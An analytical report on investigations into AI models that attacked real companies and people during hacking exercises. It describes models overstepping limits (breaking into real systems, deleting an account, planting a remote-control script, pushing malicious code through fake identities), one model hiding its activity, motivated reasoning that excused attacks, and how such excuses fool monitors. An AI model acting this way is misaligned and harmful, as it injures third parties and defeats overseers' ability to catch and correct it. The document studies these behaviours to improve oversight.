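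The company considers the inspection results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not reflect its internal beliefs. It considers their agreement with the follow-up questioning notable. But the signs of rationalization came from answers to those questions, so they are not separate evidence. The 44 mismatches in the run itself are more useful because the model produced the run's text before anyone questioned it.

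The July account came from reading without any comparison, although reading is one of the two methods Anthropic trusts most. The company overturned that account by comparing the run with fresh copies and comparing edited replays with unedited ones. A good control may therefore matter more than the choice of method, and Anthropic gives no control for the 19% or the 4%.

### Goals beyond the exercise

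Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 was reckless, meaning it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no evidence that the model had goals beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 never stopped trying to solve the problem and, unlike early versions of Mythos Preview, did not try to hide what it had done.

The search for a simulated upload site supports this conclusion, as does the model's decision to stop looking for money once it found a way to proceed without it. But most of the researchers' questions and edits tested whether Mythos 5 believed the internet was real, and few would have revealed a wish to keep access after the exercise. The researchers also asked some open-ended questions about the situation, but the model explained its conduct so selectively that it might have left out any other aims it had.

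The run also ended before Mythos 5 had found the flag, so nobody saw what it would have done with the email account, the package or the security company's credentials once it no longer needed them. Researchers could replay the run from a point after the package went live, let the model find the flag, and watch whether it took the package down or kept using the credentials. This would test for lasting power-seeking more directly than another question about the simulation.

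So far, the evidence better supports the view that Mythos 5 was recklessly pursuing one task than the view that it seeks access in general. This is least certain for the security company's database, because Anthropic's account explains why Mythos 5 might have thought entering it was harmless but gives less detail about what the model expected to gain there.

### METR's inquiry

Anthropic was assessing its own model, often with other Claude models as graders. It had an interest in finding a narrow fault that better training could fix, and it found roughly that. However, its September account is harsher than its July one, and the company admits to a training decision that probably made the model worse. It also says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

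Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its interpretation of the run. The other methods require access to the model, so Anthropic's agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently may matter more than the published transcript. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it.

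METR does not appear to have published findings from this inquiry by early November 2026. It has published two other works on Anthropic that readers could easily mistake for those findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's own risk report, and describe the review as relatively lightweight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that this assessment is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

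METR has some financial independence from the companies it studies. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In the acceleration study, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping confidential information from other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing. If similar terms apply to the incident inquiry, readers may learn whether METR agrees that Mythos 5 had no goals beyond the exercise without seeing much of the evidence for its view.

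## Two other Claude incidents in which the stated reasons fared differently

Anthropic ran the same tests on two other models that had attacked real companies during capture-the-flag exercises. One was Claude Opus 4.7, which is older than Mythos 5, and the other was an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Both models' explanations for why the attack was acceptable held up better than Mythos 5's claim about a simulation.

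### Mistake, negligence and pretext

Suppose the agent with the thirty rented machines still has them all on Saturday and explains that the job runs until Sunday, but the job ended on Friday. The agent may have made an honest mistake because the group's calendar gave the wrong date. It may have been negligent and assumed the end date without checking the calendar. Or the reason may be a pretext, and the agent would have kept the machines regardless of when the job ended.

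A counterfactual edit can show that a stated reason is a pretext. The group tells the agent that the job is over. If the agent then returns the machines, its belief about the date mattered. If it keeps them and offers a new reason, the date was probably a pretext, though the agent might have had two real reasons, each sufficient on its own.

The edit can't be used to tell a mistake from negligence, because correcting the date gets the machines back in both cases. To tell which it was, the group has to find out how the agent formed its belief. The group can check what evidence the agent had, whether a fresh copy reads that evidence correctly, and whether the agent investigated before doing anything harmful.

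Biased reasoning can pass the first test and fail the second. An agent that wants to keep the machines may talk itself into believing the Sunday date and then sincerely act on that belief. Correcting the date would change its behaviour, which would seem to clear the agent, even though it believed the date because it wanted to keep the machines.

### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user on a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else that belonged to the company. It found the live website of a real company with a nearly identical name. Over roughly the next 150 actions, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company, and the figures below come from the most aggressive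 one.

In its chain of thought, Opus 4.7 called the website and its users real. When the researchers paused the run and asked whether the company was real, it said yes in 89% of answers and was unsure in the rest. In 75% of answers, it also said that it was authorized to access the system, and it was unsure in the rest. Its usual explanation was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organizers of the exercise.

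The researchers then edited the record to test both beliefs.

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 only read pages or data | Replays in which it altered data, scanned the system or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Registration record showing that the business is years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
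| Note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference, as Anthropic expected, because the model already thought the company was real. The notice, which contradicted the model's belief that it had permission, cut the activity by two thirds and the more aggressive kind by nine tenths. Palisade's models had also cited a rule about whose instructions counted, but when the researchers tested it, their behaviour changed in the opposite direction to the one the rule implied, whereas Opus 4.7's behaviour changed in line with its stated reasons.

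The operator's note had a larger effect than the company's notice, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model believed it had permission, because a model may obey a direct order whatever it believed before. The company had no authority over the model, so the effect of its notice is more likely to reflect a change of mind about permission. The notice might also have made the model more cautious in general. The researchers could check this with the opposite edit, a notice welcoming participants in the exercise. If the model attacks because it believes it has permission, the attack rate should rise above 69%.

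Opus 4.7's response to being blocked also fits its stated reason, because a model that is relying on permission has a reason to stop when an action is denied. In a limited number of replays, the researchers added a safeguard that denies dangerous actions, taken from Anthropic's coding product. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company and went back to reconnaissance, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar.

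### Why Opus 4.7 was still negligent

Opus 4.7 had poor grounds for its belief. It could reach the company's website from the exercise network, and the name matched. When the researchers replayed key moments, only 1.5% of reruns included chain-of-thought questions about who owned the system or whether the model had permission.

It was also uncertain enough that it should have checked. The researchers asked it to divide its confidence between three descriptions of the system it attacked. On average, it gave 47% to a system owned by a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to one built for the exercise, and 25% to one owned by a real company with no connection to the exercise.

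Opus 4.7 gave up its belief that it was authorized when the researchers questioned it. In one exchange, it put the chance that it was authorized at 95%, because it thought taking part in the exercise was itself the authorization. When the researchers asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 replied that it did not, listed actions it should not have taken, and stopped pursuing the flag. It conceded the point in every answer to this question. Mythos 5, by contrast, had lowered its estimate and carried on when asked why it was proceeding despite a 5% chance that the target was real.

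The 100% rate partly reflects the question's wording, though. The question also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission, which strongly hints at the right answer. A compliant model might give up even a valid claim when asked this. Researchers could test for that by asking the same question in a run where the organizers really had arranged access.

Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and the closest equivalent here is to give other models the same record at the point where Opus 4.7 found the company. Opus 4.7 held back on its next turn about 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 about half the time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 82%. Most of the other models usually went ahead, so the error was common but avoidable given that record.

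It is less clear how far this account applies to the other three runs. Anthropic's July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that the model recognized the system as real in all four runs but argued in only two that the company must be part of the exercise. In the other two, the model may have assumed it had permission without writing that down.

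### The internal research model's sealed replica

The internal research model lost its target machine partway through the exercise because the environment automatically shut it down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and ended up on the internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it then tested whether the internet was real, writing roughly 50,000 tokens of reasoning on the question. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet.

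From there, it assumed nearby systems were targets belonging to other competitors. It broke into one that belonged to an unrelated company, downloaded files and installed a script to control the system remotely. More than 450 actions after it began attacking the nearby systems, it recognized the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

Some of the evidence pointed to a simulation. A well-known public storage folder was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. But providers also returned genuine security certificates. When the researchers showed a separate copy of the model each piece of evidence from this period, it judged that 66% pointed to the real internet. During the run, the model had interpreted only 31% that way, with 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous.

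This gap is much narrower than the one between 79% and 1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic notes that the comparison favours the internal model because it covers only the period when that model was debating the question. The model decided that it was in a simulation in 75% of replays of that period, so the error wasn't bad luck.

So the internal model was less negligent than Opus 4.7 but still biased. In another set of replays, the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It never attacked the targets, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching for something it may attack will sooner or later mistake a real system for a simulated one.

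The internal model was also more willing than Mythos 5 to admit bias. The researchers told it that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased. It conceded this at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them, and in 28% it changed its conclusion to say the environment was real. A leading question like this invites agreement, but Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked just after the decisive step in its own run.

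### A promise with a condition

The researchers also asked the internal model whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it indicated that it would not attack a real target, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

The model may still have been sincere. An actor can sincerely say that he would never fire a real pistol, and then fire one because he thinks it is a prop. To test the model's sincerity, researchers had to change what it believed, so they wrote the start of its reasoning for it at the point where it had originally stopped. When they wrote that the target was a real company, the model stopped in every replay. This result and the replays that contained only unambiguous evidence suggest that the model would usually keep its promise. Its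 weakness was that it rarely concluded that the condition applied.

The natural language autoencoder gave some sign of pretext. In 10 of the 210 answers, its descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalization, by the standard the researchers used for Mythos 5. They found no reliable sign of rationalization in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and chose to stop. Anthropic takes this contrast as a hint that the model sometimes built justifications when it should have known better.

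The contrast is weaker than it sounds. If the comparison answers were the 15 left over from the 225, a tool that flagged 5% of answers at random would flag none of those 15 almost half the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). As with Mythos 5, the tool's output may also just reflect the text, since an answer that announces a stop contains no argument for continuing.

A passage in the original run is more troubling. After the model had established that its internet access was real, it kept building reasons to continue, which the tool's descriptions consistently labeled rationalization. In its written reasoning, the model argued that careful, limited use of exposed infrastructure was defensible because the alternative was no flag at all. That argument explains why the model wanted to act but is irrelevant to whether it was allowed to. This is the closest either model came to a pretext, and an investigator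 could have found it by reading the written reasoning.

### What a single stop is worth

In July, Anthropic treated the internal model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. The model, the company's newest, had recognized that its target was real and withdrawn without prompting, which seemed consistent with more advanced models behaving better. However, Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

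The reruns undermined this reading. When the researchers restarted the run from the point where the model had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. When they replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, the rate fell to zero. The stops therefore depended on evidence that the target was real, but the model usually continued despite that evidence.

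A long run gives even a reckless model many chances to stop. The 450 or so actions of the attack contain about 45 stretches of ten. If the model has an independent chance p of stopping in each stretch, then

P(at least one stop) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁵

With p at 5.5%, the result is about 92%. The true chance was probably lower before the company's name appeared, but even 1.5% would give about 49%. A stop somewhere in such a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the model is careful, because a model that nearly always continues could easily produce one too. The timing is more informative, since a careful model would have stopped much sooner.

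Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent. If they are strongly correlated, a model that continues once may continue indefinitely, and the original stop would have been unusually lucky. Even so, the internal model did better than most of the eight other models that researchers gave the same record. Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time, Mythos 5 stopped less than 1% of the time, and the other six never stopped.

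### Offering a way out

The researchers also changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason to think a fault had made the task impossible. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started just after it discovered its target was gone, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started while it was debating whether the internet was real.

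A model that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to refuse this offer, because accepting meant losing the chance to gain more. But the model had not yet broken into the other company's system, so it had little to give up. Researchers could make the test harder by offering the same exit after the break-in, when the model had a working remote-control script. Anthropic does not report whether the model removed that script when it stopped.

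In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined only briefly, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it. The command failed because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it entered a third party's machine, collected more credentials and changed the system's settings to make access easier. Someone who saw only these actions would have good reason to suspect that the agent was securing lasting access, but the model would not have taken them if the first abort command had worked.

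## The UK AI Security Institute's inquiry into fake identities

A day after Anthropic found the first three incidents in its records, Mythos 5 began attacking real people in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a hacking exercise in 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

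When someone publicly challenged the code here, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, whereas in the package incident it had not tried to hide what it had done. It also had less reason this time to think that the internet was fake, because the Institute had deliberately provided access, while Anthropic's prompt had said there was none.

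One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. The agent was offering them to others with the same task and could gain little from them itself once its run ended, though an observer could easily take this preparation for an attempt to secure lasting access because it outlasted the run. The Institute could test how general the motive was by telling an agent that the next users would be working on something unrelated and checking whether it still left the instructions.

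The Institute thought the agent had done all this to solve the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. At first, the Institute couldn't say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

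### Asking one copy and watching another

In October 2026, the Institute published a follow-up by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The researchers restarted the model from a compaction summary, a shortened record of its earlier work, that they made at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones, such as "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some weakened the supposed link between the maintainer and the exercise, and others stated explicitly that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people.

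The researchers started the model from each edited summary, then either let it continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. For each of ten models, they ran 225 continuations, 25 at each of nine levels from no clarifications to all 16. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

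Once Mythos 5 had been given about four clarifications, its output described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, a result compatible with a true continuation rate as low as about 89%.

In the experiment, one copy of Mythos 5 answered the question and a separate copy attacked, both working from the same summary. The attacking copy may never have considered the question, so the experiment doesn't quite support Kumari's description of Mythos 5 as acknowledging the risk and then continuing. When models attacked, they reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. As with Kimi K2 Thinking's cheating, the answers show that the model could recognize the problem, but not that it did so while acting. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that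 Mythos 5's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

The researchers then added a section to the summary repeating that the people were real and telling the model not to attack them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even a few violations of such a clear order are worrying. The order did stop the model in the other 22 runs, which 16 clarifications had failed to do.

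However, the summary still contained the model's ranked plan, which included the attack. Mythos 5 may have treated this plan as a decision it had already made, and the momentum Anthropic found in its replays could have had the same effect. In Anthropic's replays, by contrast, the line about a live host that stopped the original upload appeared in the latest output, not in a summary of past work. Repeating the Institute's experiment without the plan would show how much of the persistence came from the plan.

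One clarification stated that nothing in the exercise used the project's releases, so the attack could not lead to the flag. Mythos 5 persisted, but this is still consistent with a narrow aim of getting the flag, because it seems to have dismissed the clarification. As the attack went on, it said more and more often, when asked, that attacking would help with its task. If it had believed the clarification, its persistence might have suggested a wider aim.

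### Bad arguments for one conclusion

The researchers also studied the arguments models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5's answers contained more of these on average than any other model's. The most common involved a file in the project's folder that held instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep one. It also argued that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a real competition would never authorise an attack on one, which assumes that the competition had authorised the attack.

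All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that Mythos 5 was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it complete the task acceptably. They call this motivated reasoning (Anthropic's term is biased reasoning). They think the underlying motive was probably to finish the task, but acknowledge that this is difficult to analyse.

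The errors all ran one way, which is weaker evidence of a wish to continue than it seems. The maintainer was real, so any argument for "real" had a correct conclusion, and readers may be slower to notice flaws in such an argument. A habit of calling things simulated, perhaps learned on mock websites, could also produce one-sided errors. Researchers could distinguish this habit from a wish to continue by running an exercise in which only real systems were valid targets and their owners had agreed to take part. A wish to continue would then produce bad arguments for "real", while the habit would still produce bad arguments for "simulated".

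Another experiment gives the researchers' explanation some support. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack progressed, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid arguments. In 18 runs, Claude Opus 5, acting as a grader, judged that the new command results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they were evidence for a link in 1 run and neither in 6. A fixed habit would not obviously get stronger while the evidence was against a link, although the clarifications may have had less effect as more turns passed. The command results were simulated, but Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 9% of runs.

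Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the models under investigation produced both the written reasoning and the answers, and that it's unclear how to verify them. They also say they could not have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning. The Indian Express reports the Institute's view that written reasoning alone can't show exactly what drove a model's actions. Researchers would need further experiments and more information about training to find that out.

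### GPT-6 Astra and the other models

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three other Claude models, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, and not about harm, the mismatch between answers and actions remained clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A question about harm has an obvious safe answer, which may have exaggerated the mismatch in the other three models that attacked.

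Kumari describes a separate analysis of the incident, in which Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays, so not every model attacks when started from that record.

The Institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour occurred elsewhere. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack someone outside the exercise.

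| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
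| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but neither record is fully reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 usually cited scope or harm, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognize the test.

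GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. It also reasoned about real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, compared with 40% for Mythos 5. Although the attacks still went beyond the task's instructions, a model that considers the harm and correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt isn't contradicting itself. For this reason, the researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident.

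Some of Astra's justifications did not depend on the environment being fake. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes an earlier round of the Institute's tests, in which Astra often asked for permission to attack. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes recognized an action as out of scope but went ahead because it considered the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Astra could have considered an action harmless because it believed the environment was simulated, but it could give the second reason equally well on a real system.

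### How a rationale can mislead a monitor

Companies use other models to monitor their agents, and a bad justification can mislead these monitors too. Anthropic tested monitors that review an agent's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the package incident, because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. They caught the other incidents, including one in which Opus 4.7 had written that the company it was attacking was real, a statement that would have alerted a monitor.

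The Institute found a similar problem when it used GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. According to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), the monitor missed 19% of the records containing violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card doesn't state how many records the comparison covered or explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning.

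One possible explanation is that the two models share blind spots. A monitor from the same family might find the agent's excuses unusually convincing because it would have produced similar ones. OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the Institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Running a monitor from another company on the same records would test this explanation.

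The missed violations also don't show whether the reasoning made the monitor worse overall, because it may have made the monitor more lenient towards every agent, including innocent ones. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of records contain a violation and that the reasoning cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%. The chance that an unflagged record contains a violation would rise from about 1% to 2.6%, and the chance that a flagged one does would rise from 46% to 84%. This might suit a team that can investigate only a few cases, but not one that must block every attack.

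A monitor has to judge both what an agent did and whether the circumstances made it acceptable. The actions usually show what the agent did, but the reasoning often includes the agent's own view of whether the circumstances made it acceptable. If the monitor accepts that the maintainer is simulated, it no longer treats the action as an attack on a real person.

This can happen even if the agent isn't lying. When AISI asked models in other tests whether they had cheated, those that acknowledged their actions often described them as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A monitor that looked only for signs of dishonesty would miss such cases.

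### When reading the reasoning helps

Other experiments have found that monitors do better when they can read the model's reasoning. In *CoT Red-Handed*, Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2025) instructed models to pursue a harmful side task while solving a coding problem, and used weaker models to monitor them. Reading the reasoning helped the monitors when the code alone did not reliably reveal the sabotage. But when the sabotage was obvious, misleading rationalizations in the reasoning made the monitors less accurate.

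These results suggest two reasons why the studies disagree. Code with a subtle flaw can look like an honest mistake, so a stated plan to insert the flaw adds a lot of information, but when an agent invents identities to push malicious code on a stranger, its actions already show what is wrong, and its reasoning is more likely to add an excuse. Arnav and colleagues had also told their models to do harm, so those models had a plan to write about, while Mythos 5 had no such instruction and described its targets as part of the exercise.

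An agent can still write down a harmful plan while telling people its work is harmless. In another set of tests, AISI gave models records that already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that saw only what Mythos Preview told the user could easily miss the sabotage.

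Arnav and colleagues' solution was to score the reasoning and the actions independently, then combine the scores in a weighted average:

combined score = w × reasoning score + (1 − w) × action score

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 10, w is 0.5 and a combined score of 4 raises an alarm. An obvious attack with a persuasive excuse might score 9 for its actions and 1 for its reasoning, which gives 5. A subtle flaw with an openly stated plan might score 2 and 9, which gives 5.5, so both would raise an alarm. A monitor that read the actions and reasoning together might give the attack a lower score because of the excuse. Combining separate scores worked better than monitoring actions or reasoning alone for every model and task in the study, and it caught subtle deception twice as often as monitoring actions alone.

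This method prevents an excuse from changing the action score, but it can't recover a motive that appears in neither the reasoning nor the actions. That may become a larger problem. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had already concluded from its work on GPT-6 Astra that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

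The case of the agent with the thirty rented machines is more like the subtle sabotage than the attack on the maintainer. Reserving spare machines looks ordinary, so a line in the agent's reasoning about keeping them after Friday could be the only warning, and a monitor should read that reasoning. But if the agent keeps the machines too long and gives an excuse, the monitor should check the excuse against the group's records.
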